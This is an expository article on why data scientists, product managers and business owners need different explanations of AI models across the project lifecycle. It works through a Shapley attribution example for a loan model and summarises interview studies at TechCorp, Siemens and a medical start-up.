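# Why data scientists, product managers and business owners need different explanations of AI across its lifecycle

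## AI models, their explanations and the people who ask for them

Explainable AI is a research field that develops ways to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Most of its methods are for machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases. Many of these models use so many internal numbers that nobody, including their builders, can follow how a prediction was made by reading those numbers. An explanation is information meant to help a person understand an AI system, or one of its outputs, well enough for some purpose, and people who work with the same model can have quite different purposes.

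Suppose a software company builds a model for a bank. The model has learned from the records of past borrowers to estimate, as a number between 0 and 1, the chance that a new applicant will default (fail to repay the loan). The company's data scientist, who builds, tests and corrects the model, wants to know why it makes mistakes, such as rating a group of borrowers as safe when they later stopped paying. The company's product manager, who decides what the product should do and speaks for it to clients and the technical team, needs to know what the company can promise the bank, such as how often the estimates will be right and for which applicants the bank should not rely on them. The business owner is the bank's head of lending, who is accountable for the business process and results that the model serves. The head of lending wants to know what the bank should change and how that would affect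 customers, such as whether to tighten the cut-off for approval and how many good customers the bank would then turn away.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers why a model gave one particular output, for example, "This applicant's risk came out at 0.40 mainly because of her debts." A global explanation covers how the model behaves overall, for example, "Across all applicants, debt moves the estimate more than any other input."

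Some models have a built-in global explanation because a person can read their whole structure. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, give decision trees and rule sets as examples, but add that even these become hard to understand when they are large. For a model that nobody can read, one option is to train a simpler model to imitate it. Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, did this at the European Central Bank with a model that looks for errors in a securities database. On a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original scored 0.816 and a decision tree trained to imitate it scored 0.771. The tree is easier to read, but the gap in scores means it does not treat every case as the original does.

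### Feature attribution, with a worked example

The inputs to a model are its features; in the loan model they include the applicant's debt and income. Feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known method that makes many altered copies of the case being explained, collects the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME then fits a simple model, usually with only a few features, to those weighted predictions and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

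SHAP is the other method that recurs throughout this literature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's features in the same way.

The calculation needs something to compare the applicant with. The simplest choice is one reference applicant, for example a person with typical debt and typical income, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting method Baseline Shapley. To treat a feature as "absent", one replaces the applicant's value with the reference value and runs the model again. With two features there are four combinations to run. Suppose the loan model gives these predictions:

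- 0.20 with both features at their reference values
- 0.32 with the applicant's debt and the reference income
- 0.24 with the applicant's income and the reference debt
- 0.40 with the applicant's own debt and income

The applicant's risk is therefore 0.20 above the reference applicant's, and the task is to divide that rise between debt and income. Changing debt alone adds 0.12, and changing income alone adds 0.04. The remaining 0.04 arises because high debt and low income together raise the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Each feature's apparent contribution thus depends on which is changed first. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

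| Order of switching | Added by debt | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then income | 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08 |
| Income first, then debt | 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 | 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Debt receives 0.14 and income 0.06, and the two add up to the full 0.20. In effect the method has split the leftover 0.04 equally. For n features the general formula is

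φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the value for feature i, v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S take the applicant's values, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two features both weights equal one half, which gives the table above. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty, so practical software usually estimates the values from a sample or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

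An attribution depends on the reference applicant chosen. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend reading attributions as contrasts, so the figures above explain why this applicant scored 0.40 when the reference applicant scored 0.20. If the reference applicant instead had the same debt as the real one but the typical income, the comparison would start from 0.32, and the attribution would be 0 for debt and 0.08 for income, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Lundberg and Lee's own definition of SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, not a single reference applicant, and averages over the features it treats as unknown. This is also a choice of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method in this family depends on an assumption of this kind, and they want authors to report it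 alongside the numbers.

### Counterfactuals, rules and faithfulness

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have to change in a model's input for its output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. The applicant learns this without seeing the model's internal workings. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they note that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single nearest one, because people can change some things about themselves and not others.

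The four predictions above also provide a counterfactual. Suppose the bank declines anyone with a risk above 0.30. Changing the applicant's debt to the reference level would lower the predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.24, and the bank would approve the loan. Changing only income to its reference level would lower the risk to 0.32, so the bank would still decline. An applicant who tried to work out the effect of changing debt from the attributions, by subtracting debt's 0.14 from 0.40, would get 0.26 instead of the model's prediction of 0.24.

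Rule-based explanations give conditions under which the model produces a certain output. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, includes a rule for a credit model with five conditions, among them a checking-account value of at most 0.16 and a savings value of at most 0.33. The model puts an applicant who meets all five in the "bad credit class". A second rule gives the counterfactual, in which a checking-account value above 0.50, with everything else unchanged, changes the class to good. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) measures how far a reader can trust such a rule by its precision, the expected share of cases meeting the rule's conditions for which the model gives the same prediction. If "debt above a certain level means refusal" has a precision of 0.95, the model refuses about 95 in 100 applicants with that much debt.

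Any of these explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what the model computes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. An applicant would probably believe it, because lenders care about steady jobs. An explanation that is faithful for one case can also be misleading about others. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out in their paper on LIME, the features that decide one case need not matter much to the model as a whole, so a data scientist who studies one misjudged borrower may learn little about how the model judges other borrowers.

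### The stages of a project

The AI lifecycle is the sequence of stages an AI project passes through: building, a trial with the client (often called a proof of concept), deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same division but treats deployment and monitoring as one stage. Projects often return to earlier stages.

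Data scientists do most of the building. They gather the data, choose the features, and train and compare candidate models, but they seldom work alone. Hong and colleagues count the planning before any model exists as a separate stage, because that is when data scientists ask business staff which inputs make sense, and in banks compliance staff may already be involved. For the loan model, a credit analyst might object at this stage that a feature is only a stand-in for the applicant's neighborhood.

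In the trial, the software company shows the bank an early version and sees how well it works with the bank's own data and process. The product manager, the business owner and the bank's lawyers become central. Much of the discussion is about things that attributions don't cover, such as where the training data came from and what the model cannot yet do.

Deployment connects the model to the bank's live systems. Loan officers then see its estimates while customers wait, and the results affect those customers. Before deployment, a manager must accept the risk of using the model. According to Mougan and colleagues, managers making that decision need to understand the model's overall expected gains and the probability and impact of its errors more than its individual predictions.

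Monitoring and maintenance continue for as long as the model is in use. The main worry is that conditions will change from those in the training data. For example, interest rates may rise and borrowers who were once safe may begin to default. Mougan and colleagues assign business experts to judge whether an outside event explains the change in the data, and engineers to measure how the change affects the model's performance. Retraining on newer data can also alter the explanation for a case that has not changed. An applicant might score 0.40 in both March and June, with debt as the main contributor in March and income in June. The data scientist may regard that as routine, but the business owner could see it as a change in lending policy that nobody approved.

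### Roles and job titles

A fourth role, the model validator, matters in regulated industries. The validator, who is often on the risk-management staff, checks the model against policy and regulation. Dhanorkar and colleagues list this role alongside the model developer and the "model owner", their term for the business owner.

Other authors group the people in the same workplace differently. Hong and colleagues divide them into model builders, model consumers and "model breakers", who know enough about the subject, the product or the law to find fault with a model. Product managers, domain experts and auditors are all breakers in this scheme. Mougan and colleagues separate "business experts", who act on the model's recommendations, from "high stake decision makers", who decide whether to adopt it. A business owner may well be both, and the scheme has no category for product managers. *Interpretable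 to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines six roles by a person's relation to the system. In its loan scenario, the creators are the lender's developers or an outside firm, the operators are customer-facing staff, and the executors are the senior employees who set the terms of the decision. The applicant is the decision-subject, earlier applicants are data-subjects because the model learned from their records, and the financial regulator's staff are examiners.

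Job titles vary between firms, and one person can hold several roles. Among the 22 practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed, a consulting company's chief executive and a medical doctor both worked mainly as data scientists, while a "senior analytics expert" in finance was a product manager. At a small lender, the head of lending might also validate the model. A finding about "product managers" at one company may therefore concern people who would have a different title at another.

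### From "is it explainable?" to "explainable to whom?"

Builders of rule-based expert systems in the 1980s already knew that developers wanted explanations for testing and users wanted them for reassurance, and the LIME paper noted in 2016 that interpretability depends on the audience. Around 2018, the audience became the main subject of some research. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argued that the field could not agree on what "explainable" meant because four communities wanted explanations for different reasons. Developers want to test and debug; theorists want to understand how neural networks work; ethicists, a group that includes lawyers and policy-makers, want assurance of fairness and accountability; and users want to decide whether to act on an output and how to justify doing so. The scheme distinguishes little between business roles,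 and its insurance example counts the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the customers all as "users". Tomsett and colleagues, an overlapping team, asked "to whom" a system is interpretable. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, made the philosophical argument that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person who lacks the knowledge needed for a particular purpose, so even a developer who can look up every internal number may still find it opaque. These papers drew on scenarios and earlier literature, without data from people in the roles. Interview studies by Hong and colleagues in 2020 and Dhanorkar and colleagues in 2021 began to supply that data. By 2025, the question of audience had become a starting point, as in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, which bases the design of an explanation on who needs it, what they need explained and how.

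### Three senses of "a single explanation mechanism"

If these people need different things, can one explanation mechanism still serve them all? The answer depends on what has to be single.

Sharing one explanation, in the strictest sense, means that everyone sees the same output. The data scientist, the product manager and the head of lending open the same screen and read that debt added 0.14 and income 0.06. This is cheap to build, and nobody can suspect the company of giving its client one explanation and its engineers another. Martens and colleagues doubt that it can work for everyone, because detail that helps developers may overwhelm end users, and a simplified version may not meet regulators' requirements.

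A looser arrangement keeps the same evidence and varies the presentation. A method such as SHAP computes attributions for thousands of applicants. The data scientist sees the breakdown for each badly misjudged case, the product manager sees features ranked by average influence, and the head of lending reads a sentence in plain words. If an experiment found that managers misread a chart that data scientists read easily, that would be evidence against giving everyone the same output, but not against this arrangement, because the managers might have understood a different presentation of the same numbers. The arrangement's weakness is that the attributions, however they are presented, do not include the cost to the bank of a defaulted loan.

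In the loosest sense, the parties share only a maintained record of facts about the system, and different methods and views draw on it. The record might hold a description of the training data, test results, known failures, approved uses and loss figures, as well as attributions and counterfactuals. Preece and colleagues sketched but did not build or test an early form of this, an "explanation object" that combines what several audiences need and lets each recipient take the parts they require. It has three linked layers. The first ties the explanation to the model's internal states, the second relates inputs to outputs in meaningful terms, and the third refers to the policies the system must follow. For a wildlife-monitoring system that labels an image "gorilla", the first layer would map the pixels that mattered, the second would name the gorilla features among them, and the third would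 give examples showing that the system does not label images of people as gorillas.

A shared record can include the loss figures that the head of lending needs, which attributions alone cannot provide. It also takes more work, because someone has to replace outdated test results and attributions after each retraining. Someone also has to decide who may see what, because even a simple counterfactual about income can reveal a threshold that a bank considers secret, as Martens and colleagues observe.

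## Thirty interviews at one technology company

Each looser arrangement takes a company more work, and whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much people's questions differ. To find out what people ask, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting firm headquartered in North America, which they call "TechCorp". The interviews took place in August and September 2019 and lasted about an hour each. TechCorp builds AI systems for other organizations, so its employees have to explain models to clients as well as to one another.

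All the projects involved text. Participants had worked on systems that sort statements in legal contracts, find complaints in call records or identify influential authors in medical research. Employees qualified if they had worked on such a project and had explained to someone, inside or outside the company, how AI for text works.

### The participants and the method

The 30 interviewees were 15 researchers, 7 data scientists, 3 technical strategists, 3 product managers and 2 user-interface designers, counted by the first job title listed for each. The 22 researchers and data scientists came from the technical side. People in these two roles do overlapping work at TechCorp, and their titles mainly reflect the part of the organization they report to.

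The interviewers asked who had needed an explanation, what the participant had to explain, how they did it and what difficulties they had. Many participants shared their screens to show the slides, dashboards and scientific papers they had used. The team then analyzed the transcripts and notes by affinity mapping, in which researchers group observations that seem related, name the groups, and regroup them as they read more. This method can reveal kinds of question that nobody had listed in advance, but it does not measure how common each kind is. Dhanorkar and colleagues give few counts, so a theme may come from many participants or from only one or two.

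### Building: what has the model learned?

While a model is being built, the people asking for explanations are mostly its developers. They want to know why it makes its predictions and which features of language it has learned. One researcher said explanations helped the team form hypotheses about why a model was working well. Others used them to debug a model, choose between candidate models, or compare results after the data had changed.

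Researchers also used visual tools to find the source of unwanted behavior, such as associating "he" with doctors and "she" with nurses. One researcher demonstrated a tool he had made for a language model. These models process text through a stack of layers, each containing several "heads", which relate the words in a passage to one another in different ways. He said that once developers know which head in which layer is causing harm, they can remove it and retrain the model, or adjust it to reduce the bias. An explanation that identifies a location inside the network is useful only to people who can change the network.

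Several participants restated what an opaque model had learned as a set of linguistic rules. The researchers could follow these rules, and the subject-matter experts who worked closely with them often could too. Other people found the rules far too detailed. Two different roles could use the same explanation, probably because both knew the task well.

Colleagues further from the model got less explanation of it. One researcher thought product teams needed to know only the model's accuracy and, at a high level, what types of information it considers. A product manager, however, described a "brutal, steep learning curve" before he could talk intelligently with the researchers and data scientists on his projects. A designer said she did not know how the model behind her tool worked, which left her unsure what the interface should include. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that teams sometimes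 deliberately leave their own members' needs unmet. These accounts also suggest that people who build models can underestimate what a product manager needs to know.

Some builders were already thinking about users' questions at this stage. A researcher who had helped develop a system for writing job descriptions expected users to ask how it had generated the text. Another asked himself which explanation methods he should implement, what users might ask, and whether he had the technical means to answer.

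### The trial: will it work with our data?

TechCorp usually starts a trial with a base model, which it then adapts to the client's industry. According to one researcher, the first explanation covers the data behind the base model and what the model can and cannot yet do. TechCorp and the client then discuss the client's data, task and business process, and how much time, staff and computing power the client will commit.

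Data dominated these discussions. In a project with a medical school, the doctors and scholars asked about the public medical dataset the developers had trained the model on, because they wanted to judge whether it would adapt to their own records. A data scientist said the difficulty was that her clients had collected data to run their business and now wanted to reuse it for something new. When clients began by asking what the AI could do, another participant would ask what kind of data they had.

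One project helped a public health agency watch for food poisoning. Food-safety inspectors were used to reports from a telephone helpline, where an operator could question the caller in detail. The new system inferred cases from social media posts. It could find people who would never have called the helpline, but the posts contained less detail and more noise, so the inspectors had to check them against other sources. A feature attribution could have shown an inspector that the word "stomach" raised a post's score, but not how far to rely on the post compared with a helpline report, because that depends on how each source collects its information.

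Technical explanations also failed most visibly during the trial. A researcher working with medical experts began "in the typical AI way", with a diagram of the model and even equations. After a few weeks her team dropped these and showed only examples, with a high-level description of how the model worked. A technical strategist who worked with doctors thought a system had already failed if its makers had to teach doctors AI. But he added that somebody has to understand the model, and that its makers should be able to explain it to a subject-matter expert who needs to know. Neither account includes a test of what the medical experts understood, so the support for using examples comes only from how the meetings seemed to go.

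Clients and their lawyers asked about compliance too. The lawyers supplied privacy requirements, which the developers turned into masks and filters that hide personal data. Developers and product managers then went through the result with the client, matching each requirement to a mask or filter. One product manager recalled a client asking how they could know the model was safe to use. He also expected users to ask whether the model identified a particular part of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

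### Deployment: why is this not what we expected?

Once a system is in use, questions often follow an expectation mismatch, in which the model's output differs from what the user expected. One TechCorp service produced lists of leading medical specialists, such as the top 100 people studying a certain cancer in the European Union. It had to work out which publications belonged to the same author, and it sometimes merged names wrongly. Clients who had previously made such lists by hand noticed when a name they knew was missing and wanted to know why. The technical strategist who described the service said its list had to be at least as good as the manual one.

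An explanation here can help the client tell a model error from a difference in standards. If the system has treated two authors as one, the developers should correct it. If it has ranked a famous specialist low because she has published little on this cancer, the ranking may just be based on a different standard from the client's, and the client has to decide which to apply.

Another strategist said that people generally want an explanation when something surprises them and otherwise take little notice. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, tested a similar idea with an automated text classifier. They asked participants what explanation they would prefer in various scenarios. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted none, and the rest wanted to know which features of the input had led to it. When it did not, preferences were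 divided. People who answered in their own words slightly favored an explanation of how the system worked internally, while those who chose from a list agreed less.

Riveiro (2024) reports in the lecture slides *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* that an earlier experiment with Thill did not support the idea that surprised users want a counterfactual, such as what would have put the missing specialist on the list. Riveiro concludes that no single strategy works when the output doesn't match what the user expected. The strategist's rule therefore predicts fairly well when people will ask for an explanation, but not which kind they will want.

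Explaining at the moment of surprise can also backfire. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of a system that scored each applicant's suitability. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% lower than they should have been. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers shifted these bars downward as well, so a careful reader could notice, for example, that an above-average grade was shown as lowering the score. The inaccurate scores violated expectations and lowered trust, but participants who saw the charts kept their own ratings closer to those scores than participants who did not. About 40% of the participants reported experience as recruiters,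 and the main results held when the researchers controlled for it. If clients react in the same way, an explanation could lead them to drop an objection that the data scientist needed to hear.

### Business actionability

The other theme of deployment was whether clients could act on an explanation. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "business actionability", meaning that the explanation connects to the business workflow so the reader can see what to change or decide. A data scientist said that clients often asked her whether the feature in an explanation was "something I can change in my business" and, if not, how knowing about it would help them. She called features that the client could change "mutable" and the others, such as the number of dependents on a loan application, "immutable".

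A product manager raised a related problem with compound variables, which combine several inputs into one. A loan model might multiply an applicant's debt by the number of recent credit applications. This could improve the predictions, but users struggle with compound variables because they don't match anything users recognize in their business. He wanted explanations to separate variables that imply a business action from those that do not. Before training, developers could ask subject-matter experts which variables belong together and which ones anybody can change.

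The distinction has an exact counterpart in research on what a declined applicant can do. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define "recourse" as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person can act on. For an applicant with features x whom the model f has declined, they search for the change a that solves this problem:

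minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes that are possible for this applicant. A feature is immutable if it cannot change. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For models that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the method either finds the easiest change that works or proves that none exists. In a hypothetical example, an applicant could win approval by cutting debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account. Feature attributions do not show applicants how to win approval, because a feature can count heavily against someone who cannot change it.

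These are all changes for the applicant to make, but the bank can make others. The applicant from the earlier example, with a risk of 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.30, could win approval by reducing debt. The head of lending could approve the same person by raising the cut-off to 0.40, but would then also approve everyone else with a risk between 0.30 and 0.40. To make that decision, the head of lending needs to know how many such people there are, how many will probably default and what the defaults would cost. The data scientist could instead remove or replace a feature. An explanation that mentions the number of dependents could therefore be useless to the head of lending, who cannot change that feature, but useful to the data scientist, who can take it out of the model.

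A test that asks only what the client can change may still be too narrow. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, the kinds of people who would use such systems. Each participant worked through a realistic scenario with a mock screen, choosing a drug dose or placing a student in a computer science course, and said what information they would want and what they would do with it. The researchers identified 60 kinds of action and coded every instance in the interviews. Changes in what a person thought, understood or decided accounted for 2,190 instances, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 interactions with the system. One doctor said knowing the model's variables would mainly lead to more trust in it, and conceded that this was "not an active verb".

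Much of what these doctors and teachers wanted was information from outside the model. They asked most often for sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, to compare with the system's advice. They also wanted to know who had made the system, what other users had decided and how quickly someone would respond to a reported error. None of the 14 was accountable for a business process as a head of lending is, but their answers make it likely that a business owner could use an explanation that identifies nothing the business can change, for example to decide how far to rely on the model.

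### A confusing chart and a change of staff

One product manager described presenting LIME explanations to business users. His team first showed them a chart with percentages. The users found it confusing and complained that the figures "didn't add up to the confidence rating". They asked for a text summary instead.

Their complaint was reasonable. LIME's numbers are the weights of a simple model fitted around one case, and they need not add up to the original model's confidence. Even SHAP values add up only to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's, which in the loan example was 0.20 out of a score of 0.40. A data scientist knows this, but a business user who sees percentages beside another percentage will naturally expect them to match.

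The episode is a reason not to give everyone the same output, but different outputs can still share the same evidence, because a text summary can draw on the same LIME results. The study does not show whether users understood the summary better. They may find a short text easier because it leaves out the numbers that made them suspicious, but those numbers might have been a useful warning about the method.

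The same product manager described a financial client whose own data science team initially looked after the model. In later work with that client, nobody held a data science role, and IT operations staff with little AI experience became responsible for the model. Explanations written for the data scientists would have relied on knowledge that the operations staff lacked, so they had to change even though the organization, the system and the responsibility stayed the same. A company that prepares its explanations at launch can easily miss the need to revise them when different people take over.

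### Roles, stages and questions

The table lists the questions participants described. The last column shows whose account each row is based on, because TechCorp's employees reported most of the clients' questions. Some actions are implied in the accounts rather than stated.

| Role | Stage | Question | Useful form | Action that follows | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher or data scientist | Building | What has the model learned, and why does it predict this? | Linguistic rules, visual tools, low-level settings | Debug, retrain or choose another model | Researchers and data scientists themselves |
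| Product manager | Not tied to one stage | What does the model consider, and how accurate is it? | High-level concepts with an accuracy figure | Discuss the product with builders and clients | A researcher, with a product manager's account of learning about AI |
| Client's subject-matter expert | Trial | Will a model trained on other data suit ours? | Description of the training data, worked examples | Judge whether the model fits the task | Researchers |
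| Client and its lawyers | Trial | Is the model safe to use, and does it meet our legal requirements? | Each requirement matched to a data mask or filter | Agree on how to handle personal data | A product manager and other participants |
| Client using the output | Deployment | Why is a result we expected missing? | Account of what happened in that case | Correct an error or settle a disagreement | Technical strategists |
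| Business owner or business user | Deployment | Can we change this in our business? | Text summary tied to things the business controls | Change a business decision or process | A data scientist and a product manager |

The questions also build on one another. Dhanorkar and colleagues noticed that a high-level overview at the start gave the parties a shared understanding, and that people asked for detail about individual outputs later, once they had seen the model at work. They suggest supporting this progression with documents such as Model Cards, which summarize a model's properties, and with interfaces that reveal detail gradually.

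Despite their differences, builders and clients both wanted explanations they could act on. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose the term "business actionability" partly to distinguish the clients' version of this need from the builders'. Questions about how developers had built the model and why it had produced a given output arose throughout the lifecycle. A shared explanation could meet some of these needs, especially the need for an overview.

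### Why the questions differ

The most convincing reason in these accounts for giving people different explanations is that people make different decisions. A researcher who may remove part of a network needs to know which part, while a medical expert deciding whether to continue with a trial needs to know about the training data. More education would not end this difference, since a medical expert with a degree in machine learning would still have to ask whether the training data resembled the hospital's records.

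An audience's prior knowledge affects the form of an explanation more than its subject. The team that replaced equations with examples was still explaining how the model worked. Participants disagreed about how much technical detail their audiences could handle. One researcher said that, with some audiences, a discussion might cover only precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). A product manager preferred to leave out performance figures because "numbers can be a point of discomfort". A designer said that business people care about numbers, but only as they relate to the business problem.

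Reactions to an accuracy figure can vary a lot within one profession, as Mansi and colleagues found when they interviewed teachers. One teacher said that a good figure would motivate people to use the system. Another was unsure what accuracy meant and supposed that 95% was good, but then asked what would happen to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to get an error corrected. A business owner would do well to ask the same question, which this teacher would not have raised if the designers had left out the figure to avoid causing discomfort.

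The explanation a person needs also depends on their responsibilities. A model's developer, owner and validator could all look at the same prediction, but each has to answer for something different if it turns out badly. How directly a person sees the model's output matters too. The service that listed medical specialists showed its results directly to clients, who could see at once that a name was missing. In another project, a text classification model fed a larger platform for finding obligations in legal contracts. A client might see a classification error only as a fault in the platform, and the developers of the next step would be best placed to notice it.

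Limits on disclosure are a different kind of reason, because they affect the explanations people receive rather than the ones they need. TechCorp had proprietary technology to protect. "We never sit down and explain," said one technical strategist, who also thought that clients who found errors in the list of specialists were owed an account of what had happened. Presumably he was willing to explain an error but not the technology behind it. A data scientist said developers had to inform users without revealing too much about how the model worked. There were also privacy risks. In a project that used a workplace forum to predict employee engagement, a researcher warned that an explanation could make it easy to infer which employee or department had written a post.

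If a client gets a short summary and the data scientist gets the full analysis, the client may need less detail, or TechCorp may prefer not to share it. The interviews contain evidence of both reasons, and in many cases an outsider could not tell which one applied.

### Second-hand evidence about business owners

None of the 30 participants was a client or a business owner. Dhanorkar and colleagues explain that they could not reach such people because the projects were proprietary. The study's findings about business owners therefore rely on what suppliers remember of their customers. Recollections of what clients said, such as a data scientist's report that they often asked whether they could change a feature, are better evidence than participants' judgments about clients. A participant who says that an explanation would be "too technical" for clients may also have commercial reasons for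 keeping explanations short.

The evidence on product managers is first-hand, but it comes from only three people. Two of them worked on the same kind of product, AI for analyzing business documents, and one of those two was also a technical strategist. The third monitored the performance of deployed AI. His interview is the source of the LIME chart, the compound variables, the handover to IT operations, and the distinction between model owners and validators. If his clients were unusual, much of what the study adds about business users would be unrepresentative.

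The design also makes it hard to separate the effects of role from those of stage. Clients appear mainly in the trial and after deployment, while researchers talk mostly about building. A client might be interested in training data because they are a client, because they know little about the base model, or because everyone at that stage has to decide whether to continue. Separating these possibilities would require asking people in several roles the same questions at the same stage. The study also recruited only people who had explained AI to someone else, so projects in which nobody asked for an explanation, or in which one explanation satisfied everyone, were less likely to come up.

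The restriction to text matters most when businesses need explanations they can act on. A loan model has named inputs, such as debt, that somebody may be able to change. An explanation of a text model often highlights words, and a manager cannot change the words in a customer's complaint. This is probably why the data scientist borrowed her main example from lending. The interviews also took place in 2019, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use at work. In November 2026, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* still found a lack of systematic comparisons of different stakeholders' needs for generative AI.

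The study is strong evidence that different people asked builders at one firm different questions, and that those questions changed as projects advanced. It is weaker evidence about why, and it cannot show what business owners would have said themselves. Later interview studies at other companies and in other sectors were a chance to ask them directly.

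## Interviews in other companies and sectors

Later studies also reached few business owners, but several interviewed product managers, project managers and executives. They cover factories, a medical start-up, banks and companies that use large language models. People in different roles asked for different things in all of these settings. But most roles shared some needs, and some differences depended more on a person's experience or current task than on their job.

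### Early findings: tools for engineers

Two studies had looked at several companies before Dhanorkar and colleagues published theirs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on two sets of interviews. In the first, Fiddler Labs conducted about 20 interviews with technology and finance teams that did not yet use explanation tools, asking what problems they had in deploying models. In the second, roughly 30 people at about 20 organizations were asked who received the explanations their firm had deployed and how the firm evaluated them. Engineers benefited most, using explanations to trace errors in their own models, while other people gained little. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), from a follow-up workshop, adds that much of the research had yet to reach end users or regulators in any working system.

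Hong and colleagues identified "breakers" alongside the builders and consumers of models. Breakers, such as product managers, look for a model's faults, so they need explanations that expose its weak points as well as ones that reassure clients. Hong and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Bhatt and colleagues, because a company can explain a lot in meetings while its explanation software serves only its engineers.

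The imbalance was still present between October 2025 and April 2026, when *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Among builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. The "builders" include product staff as well as developers, so the survey does not show whether product managers are as well served as engineers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, and found that systems too rarely indicated how certain their outputs were.

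### Industrial companies, stage by stage

*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the lifecycle outside TechCorp. It draws on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Most worked in industrial automation or on self-driving vehicles. The paper's breakdown by role lists 13 managers, team leads and salespeople, and 11 data scientists, although its text gives the number of data scientists as 19. The researchers also worked at Siemens.

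During data collection, data scientists rely on domain experts to tell them which data matter. Explanations become useful once a first model exists, because data scientists can then see which features it depends on and check the quality of those data first. While the model is being improved, domain experts want explanations in the terms of their field. For example, a model might learn from raw sensor readings over time, but an engineer might find an explanation in terms of frequencies easier to follow.

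When evaluating a model, data scientists used LIME and similar methods to trace particular errors. These methods helped them see whether the model had learned meaningful relationships, but often could not show whether it was ready for deployment. That also depends on how well the model performs on new or changing data. Data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for systems they could not test thoroughly, and some thought explanations would reduce that burden.

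After deployment, users wanted guidance and a way to investigate the causes of a result. Some had no interest in the model itself, but those accountable for errors needed to know more about it. The people who monitor the system had the most needs. They wanted to know what kind of fault had occurred, how urgent it was, what to do and what would happen if they did nothing, none of which a ranking of features shows.

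Interviewees disagreed about who would monitor the AI. Some expected service technicians or machine operators to do it, while others thought only data scientists could. A few would watch a business measure, such as a factory's throughput, and investigate the AI only if that measure fell. In that case, a business owner might be the first to ask for an explanation.

The managers and salespeople had a commercial interest in explanations. As customers learned more about AI, they expected more from suppliers, and an explainable product could stand out from its competitors. But customers' trust also depended on the supplier's brand and business habits. Decker and colleagues found it hard to confirm that companies treated explainability as a strategic priority.

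### Software for reading chest X-rays

For *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021) followed a Nordic start-up for six months while it developed LungX, a product meant to help hospitals decide which COVID-19 patients needed care most urgently. LungX looks for signs of disease in a chest X-ray, scores how much of the lungs they affect on a scale from 0 to 12, and gives the patient a low, medium or high priority. They held nine interviews with seven employees: the chief executive, the chief technology officer, two developers, the product owner, a medical annotator who labeled training images, and the officer in charge of clinical operations.

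They identified four groups with different concerns. The development team wanted to know how well the model performed and whether its training data were sound. Medical experts had to check the labels and the results. Clinicians would need to know what the output meant and how far to rely on it, and patients might want to know the reasons for a decision about their care.

The product owner, who was also a doctor, distinguished between two kinds of clinician. A radiologist can find common problems in an X-ray quickly, so would benefit mainly from a fast risk score. A junior doctor in an emergency department might need help finding the problem. The two would use the same screen for different purposes because their experience and tasks differ.

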